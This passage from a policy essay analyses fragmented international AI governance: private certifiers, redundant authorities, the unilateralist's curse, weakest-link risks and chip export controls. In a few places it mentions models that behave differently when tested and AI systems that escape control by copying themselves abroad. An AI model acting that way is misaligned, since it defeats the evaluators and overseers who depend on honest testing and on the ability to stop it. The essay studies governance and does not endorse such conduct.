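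Each developer also interprets the thresholds in its own framework and can rewrite them. California law now requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can at least see changes. Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy research centre, found that companies report on their governance inconsistently, that outside scrutiny varies a lot, and that companies usually choose speed over safety when the two conflict.

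Developers also adjust to each other. This process is supposed to make polycentric governance work, but it sometimes leads to weaker rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included a public acknowledgement and a check that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. If every developer had the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

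According to the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Policy Tracker*, six American companies (Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic) have all agreed to have internal oversight, teams that monitor safeguards, independent outside audits and a board-level review committee. The agreement has no penalties, and companies need not publish the audit results. An auditor may therefore find a serious fault that no regulator, customer or competitor hears about, unless a law requires the company to report it.

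Outside research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have tested models from several developers for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. They often have more technical knowledge than government departments, but they need a developer's permission to inspect its models. The developer also decides what they can see, how much time they have and what confidential details they may publish.

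Insurers can influence companies that ignore an evaluator, because they can charge more or refuse cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, publishes a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), arranges audits against it and offers insurance to companies that pass.

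Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses, because insurers can learn from past claims what a risk costs. They have no past claims for an AI catastrophe, and one event could bankrupt an insurer that covered many users of the same model. A developer also has little reason to insure against losses larger than its own wealth, because it could never pay them.

### Two plans for licensing private regulators

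Private checks would be worth more if a government stood behind them, and two proposals show how that could work. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the more demanding one in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail, and that self-regulation lacks democratic legitimacy. Their scheme separates the choice of goals from the choice of methods:

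1. A government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious errors in software that approves loans.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods can achieve those results.
3. The law requires AI companies to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but each company chooses which one.
4. The regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and monitors them, perhaps with AI tools of its own.
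5. The government checks the results and can punish a regulator or take away its licence if its clients do badly.

Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, as ordinary companies do. A regulator could also hold licences from several governments, so a company selling in Brazil, Japan and Kenya might deal with one regulator while each government still set its own goals. Countries would get some of the efficiency of a world agency without needing a global decision procedure.

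It is hard to judge regulators by their results when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. That averages one catastrophe a century, so decades without one would hardly show whether the regulators were careful. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires some of the expertise it was trying to get from them.

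Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance also relies on licensed private bodies, but it would let developers choose whether to join:

1. A legislature authorises a public body to license private organisations that set and check safety standards.
2. A developer may ask one of them for certification.
3. A certified developer gains protection from some lawsuits, mainly over harm that customers cause by misusing its model.
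4. The private organisation can withdraw the certificate if the developer breaks the standard.
5. The public body regularly reviews the private organisations and can revoke a licence, for example if one ignores its clients' violations.

Under Ball's plan, a developer accepts oversight in exchange for more certainty about when it will be liable. The liability protection would not cover the developer's own reckless or deceitful conduct. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, took a similar approach but stalled in committee.

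Under the bargain, someone who loses money to a fraudster using a certified model could sue only the fraudster, who may be impossible to find. The developer would also have less reason to go beyond the standard. But if courts rarely made developers pay for misuse anyway, the protection would be worth little and few developers would join. An American certificate also would not stop a victim from suing in Germany, so a developer with worldwide sales would still face many legal systems.

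### Would certifiers compete by being lenient?

Both plans let developers choose the organisation that checks them, and developers will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their complicated mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that soon collapsed.

The usual reply is that the threat of losing their licences deters certifiers from lowering their standards. Suppose a certifier has 20 clients that each pay $1 million a year, and it could win another by being more lenient. Its income would rise from $20 million to $21 million, but it would get nothing if the government discovered the leniency and revoked its licence. Over one year, leniency would raise its expected income only if the chance of discovery were below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

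Frontier AI has few developers, though, so a certifier might have only two clients. If being lenient could win it a third, it would gain whenever the chance of being caught was below one in three. The threat of losing its licence is therefore much weaker in the part of the market where mistakes could do the most harm. The government would also hesitate to revoke a licence if that left a major developer without a certifier.

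Another reply is to pay certifiers differently. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market of private AI regulators using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread. They warned against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. AI companies would probably learn how much effort regulators make and adapt to it, so regulators would have little reason to develop better tests. They recommended that governments reward regulators except when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. This requires governments to be able to sometimes discover what a regulator missed.

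The strongest evidence that such changes work comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and many auditors falsely reported that the factories met the limits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors later earned more for accuracy. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories reduced pollution.

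AI certification could copy this arrangement by having a public body assign the certifier and collect the fee. Developers could then no longer choose their certifier, and that choice was supposed to make regulators compete, although certifiers could still compete for licences. Repeating a test of a frontier model is harder than measuring smoke again, because the methods are new and the model may behave differently when tested. Government institutes are the obvious candidates to repeat the tests, so private certification would also need strong public testers.

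### Three questions about the patchwork

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues expected international AI governance to remain fragmented for some time. They wanted people to monitor whether the separate bodies were organising themselves or were inadequate. Their test was whether the rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being ordered to.

Direct contradictions between AI rules are fairly rare. CERRE (2026), a think tank in Brussels, compared the United States, China, the EU and several middle powers, and found that all of them have broadly the same main goals, from preventing harm to promoting innovation, but rank them differently. A developer can usually satisfy several governments at once, for example by publishing a framework for California and giving the European Commission access to the same model.

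Overlap is more common. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2026. That month, it also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a separate law on digital services, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026). OpenAI now has to follow two sets of EU rules for closely related products. That costs money, but one set may also cover a problem that the other misses.

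Rules conflict more seriously when they concern what a model may say or who may use it. China requires AI-generated content to agree with Communist Party doctrine, so a chatbot that complies there would be unacceptable to many users elsewhere. Companies can handle this by offering different versions. That was not possible in June 2026, when American export controls barred foreigners from Anthropic's models and left European customers with no version of those models they could lawfully use. Security rules are a small share of all AI rules but cause most of the serious conflicts.

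Technical bodies work together quite well, at least among allies. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and the British institute was still testing American models in 2026. In 2025 the institutes' network tested AI agents in several languages to see whether different teams would get comparable results. Testing by a foreign institute gives a developer a second opinion from people who do not answer to its own government.

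Sector regulators have older links with each other. American, British and Canadian medical regulators published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021, and an international forum of regulators adopted a similar list in 2025. Aviation agencies have long had agreements to recognise parts of each other's certification work. They do not yet know how to certify a neural network, but these agreements should help once they do.

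Some AI bodies have merged instead of competing. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, but the G7 did not approve it in 2019. A smaller version started in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 members. It grew to 29 members and joined with the OECD in 2024. No authority above these governments ordered the merger. The two bodies had overlapping members and experts, so working together took fewer resources.

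Political coordination is much weaker. China signed the declaration at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain but not the one at the next summit, in Seoul. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. China also stayed outside the network of institutes, although it has set up a domestic network of universities and research centres for AI safety.

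The United States and China moved further apart on AI in the summer of 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In June, the G7 discussed a framework for "trusted partners" on which developing countries had no say, according to the technology news site The Next Web (2026). At the UN meeting in July, the American side argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese side presented cheap open models as a public good. China launched WAICO about a week later. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements. The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI.

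The divide is only partial. On 2 September, China joined the other G20 innovation ministers in a consensus statement on emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the start of an American answer to WAICO. It supported innovation and workforce training, which governments agree on more easily than restrictions. Washington and Beijing have also announced official talks about AI safeguards but have given few details.

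Unofficial talks between the United States and China have lasted longer than official ones. Experts from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have kept meeting about AI and national security through periods of high tension. Brookings (2026) attributes this to mutual interest rather than trust, since both governments fear that AI could cause unintended escalation. These experts can test an idea before officials commit to it, but they cannot make either government adopt it.

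Most coordination takes place inside blocs, and it is weakest between the two countries that train most of the leading models. AI authorities therefore only partly meet Vincent Ostrom's conditions for a polycentric system to perform well. They cooperate to a fair extent but have no reliable way to settle conflicts between the great powers.

Authorities notice gaps in AI governance and sometimes fill them. Britain created an institute to test frontier models when nobody in government could, and other countries copied it. American states wrote rules for frontier developers while Congress did not. According to EconoTimes, Australia announced plans in November 2026 for six safety duties on frontier companies and a regulator able to impose significant penalties, but had not set a date for the bill.

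Countries without much computing power have begun to pool resources. Brazil's AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African initiative is developing models in African languages and charging for services in local currencies. Chatham House hopes such coalitions will make their members less dependent on the United States and China.

Most of the remaining gaps are in areas where one party would have to give up power. Military AI is outside both the EU's AI Act and the main duties of the Council of Europe's treaty. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, fewer than half of the governments present endorsed a non-binding statement, and neither the United States nor China did. No international body can stop a government from letting a developer publish a dangerous open-weight model.

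Governments can see this gap. In September 2026, 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). European officials were also hoping for a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, according to Uuk (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Meanwhile, the European Commission was filling part of the gap by using its existing powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

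### Is a network the best design?

Kerry and colleagues, writing for Brookings in February 2025, saw this kind of patchwork as an advantage. They thought it premature to put AI governance under one body, because the technology is changing quickly and no government or agency knows enough to manage it alone. The UN Secretary-General and the heads of OpenAI had called for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues instead wanted a network of networks, modelled on the internet.

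They make three main arguments. Different groups can work on different problems at the same time, so work moves faster than it would in one large negotiation. Duplicate efforts serve as natural experiments, and as backups if one of them fails. A good idea can also spread from a small group to a larger one. Their best example is the G7, which agreed a code of conduct in 2023. The OECD built a reporting system for the code, and about 50 other governments joined a group that supports it.

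Events since then support the argument about backups. The United States lost interest in international AI governance in 2025 and renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute kept testing models, the EU gained enforcement powers, and the UN panel started work despite American opposition. A single agency that depended on American money and consent would have been much more vulnerable, as the World Trade Organization's appeals body was.

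The argument about speed has held up less well, because the network has produced forums and principles quickly but duties slowly. The Takshashila Institution notes that summits and partnerships have led to no binding agreement. The G7, which Kerry and colleagues praised for spreading ideas, has become one side of a rivalry, and this gives countries in WAICO a reason to distrust what it produces. Kerry and colleagues did predict that alliances of like-minded states would cooperate most deeply and that talks between the United States and China would remain narrow.

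Metcalfe's law holds that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of its members. Ten AI governance bodies can form 45 pairs, and 40 can form 780. But each useful pair needs staff, meetings and some shared vocabulary, so the work of keeping in touch can grow as quickly as the value. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes global AI governance as increasingly fragmented and covers tools meant to make it more coherent.

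The comparison with the internet is helpful up to a point. Internet traffic can take another route when one cable breaks, and information about AI risks can likewise come from another source. If the American institute stops publishing test results, the British one may still publish its own. But a ban on releasing an open-weight model fails if even one country is lax. The internet also works only because every computer follows the same basic protocols, and the two leading AI powers have not agreed on even a small set of common rules for the most dangerous models.

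## When do more authorities mean fewer dangerous mistakes?

More authorities mean fewer dangerous mistakes if all of them must approve a risky step, but more if one approval is enough. For other AI risks, each authority's efforts add to everyone else's. How well many authorities can protect people therefore depends mostly on the kind of danger.

### Every approval or any approval

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who accept or reject projects and sometimes judge them wrongly. In a hierarchy, by the paper's definition, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator accepts it. In a polyarchy, any evaluator can approve a project alone, so a rejected project gets another chance elsewhere. If the evaluators are equally good in both systems, a polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. Five governments that could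 each veto an AI model worldwide would count as a hierarchy, even though none stands above the others.

Suppose five independent authorities examine new AI models. Each approves a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.1. If all five must approve, a dangerous model gets through only if all five miss the danger, which happens with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. But a safe model is blocked if any of them rejects it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If one approval is enough, a dangerous model gets through with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, while a safe one is almost never blocked.

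| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| One authority decides alone | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All five must approve | 0.0003 | 0.41 |
| Three of five must approve | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| One approval out of five is enough | 0.67 | 0.00001 |

Majority rule does better than a single authority on both kinds of mistake. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) notes the common belief that a committee can be wiser than any of its members. However, a majority vote that bound every country would be a single decision procedure for the whole world. Polycentric governance could gain only part of this advantage, for example if authorities voluntarily held back a model that most of them had rejected.

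The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. With two authorities, the choice of rule matters only when they disagree. In the example, they disagree about a safe model 18% of the time and about a dangerous one 32% of the time. If 99 models in 100 are safe, almost every disagreement is about a safe model. Requiring both approvals is then the better rule only if a dangerous model does more than about 56 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A faulty homework chatbot would rarely do that much harm, but a model that helped someone start a pandemic easily could.

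Federations face a similar choice when they punish members that break the rules. Bednar (2012) points out in *Redundancy* that safeguards that systematically fail to react leave a federation open to opportunism, while safeguards that punish too often make its members frustrated with the system.

Authorities may also become more or less strict when the approval rule changes. In the 1985 version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz let evaluators choose their own standards and found that those who can approve a project alone screen more strictly, because they know that nobody will recheck an approval and that other evaluators have already rejected some of the projects they see. In one worked example with equal gains and losses, this caution makes the one-approval system better when most projects are bad.

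This result is less reassuring for AI. A company in the model loses money on each bad project it accepts, so it has reason to be careful. A government that allows a developer to publish a dangerous open-weight model suffers only part of the harm, and its own developers may gain from the release. It also may not know that another authority has rejected the same model. Sah and Stiglitz mention labelling rejected projects as a remedy, at some cost. A shared register of refused models would provide such labels for AI, if governments were willing to report their refusals.

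The effect of one authority's decision depends on the authority and the model. The American export controls of June 2026 worked as a worldwide veto on Anthropic's newest models, whereas a refusal by the European Commission covers only Europe. An open-weight model needs only one authority's approval to be released.

### When five authorities rely on one test

The low risk under the strict rule depends on the authorities making their mistakes independently. Suppose that half the time all five rely on the same safety test, which misses a dangerous model with probability 0.2. Overall, a dangerous model would get past all five about 10% of the time, over 300 times the risk with independent judgements. Adding another hundred authorities that shared the test would not bring the risk below 10%.

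A second test would help much more. If the authorities split into two groups, each using an independently designed test, the model would pass about 2% of the time. This is a reason to limit the kind of division of labour that works well for police laboratories, where a few producers serve everyone. Countries save money by sharing tests, but for the gravest dangers they need at least two teams that do not copy each other's methods.

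Under the one-approval rule, a shared test lowers the chance that a dangerous model passes from 67% to about 44%, because the developer has fewer separate chances to find an authority that wrongly approves the model.

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlapping authorities in 1969. His article begins with an airliner whose rudder was damaged in flight. The pilot made a safe emergency landing by using other features of the aircraft to compensate, and Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy. He applied the idea to government offices, which reformers wanted to streamline until no two did the same job. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) explains that Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that unreliable parts can form a very reliable system. A second office can also catch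 mistakes that the first would never notice in its own work.

In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* (1997), Elinor Ostrom used Landau's argument to defend polycentric governance. She imagined a coast with several fisheries where any rule change has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. With one agency in charge, one change in ten would fail along the whole coast. Three independent authorities would each fail as often, but they would rarely all fail at once. Ostrom put that chance at 1 in 100, although three independent chances of 1 in 10 multiply to 1 in 1,000.

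Her argument requires the fisheries to be "relatively separable", so that bad rules in one bay do not deplete the fish in the next. Many uses of AI meet this condition. If one country's hospitals adopt a bad diagnostic model, patients in other countries are unharmed, and their doctors can learn from the failure. The release of a dangerous open-weight model does not meet the condition, so more authorities mean more chances of a worldwide failure.

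The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2004 that redundancy can make even well-guarded places less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* deals with the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan described three ways in which this could backfire, in passages that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints:

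- **Common-mode error:** one fault disables every component. An extra aircraft engine can keep a plane flying if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing used calculations of this kind in choosing two engines for its 777.
- **Social shirking:** people relax because they expect others to do the job. Spare engines don't know about each other, but guards and government agencies do.
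- **Overcompensation:** people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan explained the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way. Managers approved a launch in unusually cold weather partly because they trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed, and the cold weakened both.

Adding more AI testers might not reduce dangerous mistakes, for three reasons. Five institutes might use the same test questions, or let the same AI model grade the answers, and so miss the same problems. Each might also do less work because the other four are checking too. A developer might train a riskier model because it expects outsiders to catch whatever its own staff miss.

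But shirking would have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of the strict rule. Even if each of the five authorities carelessly passed half of all dangerous models, only 3% would get past all five, compared with 20% for one careful authority. Each would have to miss about 72% before the five did as badly as the single authority. Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because adding authorities doesn't remove them.

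*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) showed how much Sagan's results depended on his assumptions. In one of Sagan's models, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn assumed that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the force became almost perfectly effective as it grew. A larger force can also require two people for critical tasks, which protects it against a single traitor. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

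Bunn wanted evidence from mock attacks on nuclear sites because nobody knew how strong these effects were. A government could test AI institutes in a similar way by giving several of them models with a secretly planted danger, such as a hidden ability to write malicious software, and recording which institutes missed it. If they tended to miss the same dangers, a model that had passed all their tests would be much less safe than it looked.

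### The most optimistic party decides

Even authorities that all want the best for the world would allow too many dangerous releases if each could act alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges honestly whether it would do more good than harm. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it. Because any one of them can take the step, the decision rests with whoever has the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

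In the model, no party is selfish or biased, but each party's estimate of a step's value equals the true value plus a random error that is typically about one unit. A party takes the step if its estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is a bad idea. One party acting alone would wrongly take it about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with twenty it is about 97%.

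Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from 1859, when many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin did so, expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. A case closer to open-weight AI is that of the *Progressive*, an American magazine that worked out how the hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation in the late 1970s. Probably only four governments knew the secret, and each had decided to keep it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

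For open-weight models, the unilateralist's curse depends on how many developers can train a dangerous model and are free to publish it. It therefore gets worse as more companies become able to train such a model, even if no country relaxes its laws.

Each party can partly correct for the curse by becoming more cautious. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally likely, each of two parties should act only if its estimate of the step's value is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects every kind of agent. That is a fair correction to the theory, but a developer in a commercial race would still have reasons to publish after adjusting for error.

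Parties could also let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even giving the decision to the tallest person would remove the bias, but their practical suggestions are to obey existing laws or hold a majority vote. The 2016 version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, concedes that national laws do not solve international cases. If every developer obeys its own government, the country with the most favorable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

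A group can agree to pause risky work without a world authority. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, where participants agreed on safety guidelines. AI developers are also few enough to meet in one room, but they compete for customers, and some would gain a lot if the others paused.

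The curse also works in reverse when any party can block something good. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, the most pessimistic government decides. The five authorities in the earlier example would reject 41% of safe models if any one of them could block a release. Giving every country a veto over every AI model would therefore replace a bias toward releasing models with a bias toward blocking them.

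Some critics think the world has gained from people acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on the 2016 article's admission that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the American war in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The 2016 article suggests that successes may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons. For AI, the critics have a strong case about whistleblowers and ordinary open-weight models, because society can often correct a mistake, but a weaker one about a model that could kill many people, because nobody could undo its release.

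### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which separate efforts combine to produce a shared result. Sometimes the efforts add up, as when cities cut greenhouse gases. Sometimes the smallest effort decides the result, as with a city wall that protects people only as well as its lowest stretch. Sometimes the largest effort decides it, as when one country deflects an asteroid and saves everybody.

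Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies the same types to global problems, calling them aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem because the disease survives if one country fails to vaccinate. Single best efforts need only one country or a small group to act.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) applies the idea of a good that benefits every country to AI safety as a whole. But AI safety includes all three types, and many authorities do very differently on each. Suppose ten jurisdictions act independently:

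| How efforts combine | AI examples | Result with ten jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Discrimination, fraud | If each prevents 90% of an equal share of the harm, they prevent 90% together |
| Weakest link | Release of dangerous open weights, loss of control of a system | If each has a 90% chance of preventing it, all ten succeed 35% of the time |
| Best shot | Defensive research | If each has only a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 65% of the time |

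**Discrimination and fraud** suit polycentric governance best, because a lax country adds to the harm but doesn't undo everyone else's work. Fraud crosses borders more easily than biased hiring does, but each bank that detects fake voices and each police force that arrests a gang still reduces the total amount of fraud.

Preventing the release of **dangerous open weights** is close to a pure weakest-link problem, because one jurisdiction's failure is enough for a release. To have a 90% chance of preventing one, ten jurisdictions would each have to be about 99% reliable. With 190 countries at that reliability, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 15%. These figures are only illustrative, because failures would not be independent and few countries have a developer that could train such a model.

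**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop it. This is a weakest-link problem if the system can copy itself to computers in other countries, or get money and helpers there. If good defences elsewhere could contain the system, the damage would depend partly on the sum of those defences. Nobody knows which description would fit a highly capable system, so planning for the weakest-link case is prudent.

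Defensive research includes finding security holes before criminals do, developing vaccines and working out how to keep AI systems under control. Different laboratories should try different approaches, because only one has to succeed and everyone can then use the result. Successful research can also make the weakest links matter less. For example, a published model that can break into old software does less harm once people have repaired that software. But a repair protects only those who install it, so putting a best-shot success to use still takes many separate efforts.

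Governments' incentives to contribute depend on whose effort determines the result. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a public good less when the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets (the "weakest link"), and more when the largest does (the "best shot"). If one government's neglect would ruin the result for everyone, including itself, it can't leave the work to others. But if one laboratory's discovery will serve the whole world, every government is tempted to let another pay for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and participants behaved much as it predicts.

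Governments may need to pay jointly for defensive research even though one successful team would be enough. For weakest-link dangers, Hirshleifer's result gives some hope that states will do their part without a world authority, but only if they all want the same thing. A government that considers a model harmless, or expects to gain from publishing it, will not think it is failing to do its part.

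Uncertainty about how much effort is enough makes this worse. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which people contributed towards a goal without knowing exactly how much it required. This uncertainty was particularly harmful when the lowest contribution decided the result, because nobody could make up for a person who gave too little. Non-binding pledges improved the chances of success, especially in this weakest-link case. Governments regulating AI face the same uncertainty, since nobody knows how much testing makes a release safe. Voluntary pledges are therefore worth having, but they are a weak protection against a government that sees no danger.

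Rich countries can also strengthen the weak links. A government worried about foreign releases could pay for testing in countries without enough experts, much as donors pay for vaccination abroad. That would help states that lack the means to be careful, but not those that have decided to be lax.

### Can control of chips close the weak links?

One reply is that AI has few weak links, because few countries have enough advanced chips to train a dangerous model. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. If safety depended on only three jurisdictions, and each was 90% reliable, all three would succeed 73% of the time, compared with 35% for ten jurisdictions.

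The supply chain also gives several governments something like a veto. The best chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so any of the three governments could in principle stop the supply. This resembles Sah and Stiglitz's strict rule. But these governments do not decide independently. The Netherlands tightened its controls on chipmaking machines in 2023 after American pressure, and the system depends heavily on Washington's judgement.

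That judgement has changed often. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. By August it was allowing them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for it case by case. Smugglers have also evaded the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China illegally in 2024.

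Export controls have still made a difference. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But that December DeepSeek published V3, an open-weight model that competed with leading American ones. Its final training run used about 2,000 chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research.

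A fixed level of ability also becomes cheaper to reach. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued and computing prices stayed the same, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years and $16 million in four. The price of using models has fallen even faster. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024.

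Controls on chips therefore restrict the largest training runs much better than they restrict any particular dangerous ability. Three jurisdictions may be enough to control a new ability when it first appears. A few years later, ten jurisdictions might have developers that could reproduce it, and the chance that controls hold in all ten would be back to 35%.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of the best of which are open-weight, had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023. The estimates measure different things, but both suggest that an ability found only in closed models can become freely available within a year.

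A gap of several months between closed and open-weight models is still valuable for defensive research. The developer of a closed model can use that time to find security holes, and others can repair them before an open-weight model with the same ability appears. Whether governments can use such a short head start depends on how quickly they act.

Some of the few authorities that would have to close the weak links are rivals. American export controls can slow a Chinese developer, but they cannot stop it from publishing a model trained on chips it already owns. Only the developer or the Chinese government could prevent that, and the government has been promoting cheap open models.

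## Can many authorities act fast enough?

A system with many authorities can act fast enough when any one of them can stop a danger alone, but not reliably when all of them have to act. When an AI model is dangerous, somebody has to detect the danger, somebody with power has to decide what to do, and everyone with a part in the solution has to carry it out. Extra authorities usually speed up detection and slow down joint action. Their effect on decisions depends on whether they have to agree first.

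Many observers are more likely than one to notice a danger early, especially if somebody wants to hide it. On 28 April 1986 radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear power station, and Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening the Soviet government admitted the accident at Chernobyl, which had happened two days earlier.

Early detection helps others only if the observer tells them. In 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, software that hosting companies use to manage websites. One hosting company, KnownHost, saw attempts as early as 23 February, about 64 days before anyone published a warning or a fix (webhosting.today, 2026). During that time, attackers were breaking into servers whose operators had no reason to look for an intrusion.

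A decision is quickest when one body can make it without consulting anyone. A council of governments has to meet first, and its members may need instructions from home. Separate authorities avoid that delay if each can act within its own territory, but the others may still be deciding long after the first has acted.

### The first response and the last

Suppose five authorities learn of a danger on the same day and respond independently. Each takes 10 days on average. The delays follow an exponential distribution, so an authority's chance of acting in the next day is the same however long it has already waited.

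The first of the five authorities acts after 2 days on average, because any of them could be first. The second takes another 2.5 days, since only four are left, and the last three follow at intervals of 3.3, 5 and 10 days. The last authority therefore acts after about 23 days, almost half of which is spent waiting for it alone.

| Number of authorities | First acts after (average) | Last acts after (average) |
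|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 5 | 2 days | 23 days |
| 20 | 12 hours | 36 days |
| 190 | just over 1 hour | 58 days |

Having more authorities speeds up the response if only one of them needs to act, but slows it down if all of them must. A single authority would act within a day about 10% of the time, while at least one of five would do so 39% of the time. The chance that all five would act within 10 days is only 10%, compared with 63% for a single authority.

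Authorities influence each other, which can shorten the wait for the last one to act. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of the new model in less than five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU on 12 March. The United States, whose regulator had certified it, followed on 13 March, when it was nearly alone in still letting the aircraft fly. Influence can also cause delay. None of these authorities had grounded the aircraft after the first crash, when most foreign regulators still relied on the American assessment.

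### Creating an institution takes longer than using one

Slow treaty talks, such as the 91 months of the Uruguay Round, are poor evidence about how quickly an existing institution can act. A standing world body can act quickly when no powerful member objects. The UN Security Council was able to condemn Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the day it began, because it already had its members, powers and procedure. Joint action took much longer, and a military coalition drove Iraq out only in February 1991. In February 2022 the council could not condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine because Russia vetoed the resolution.

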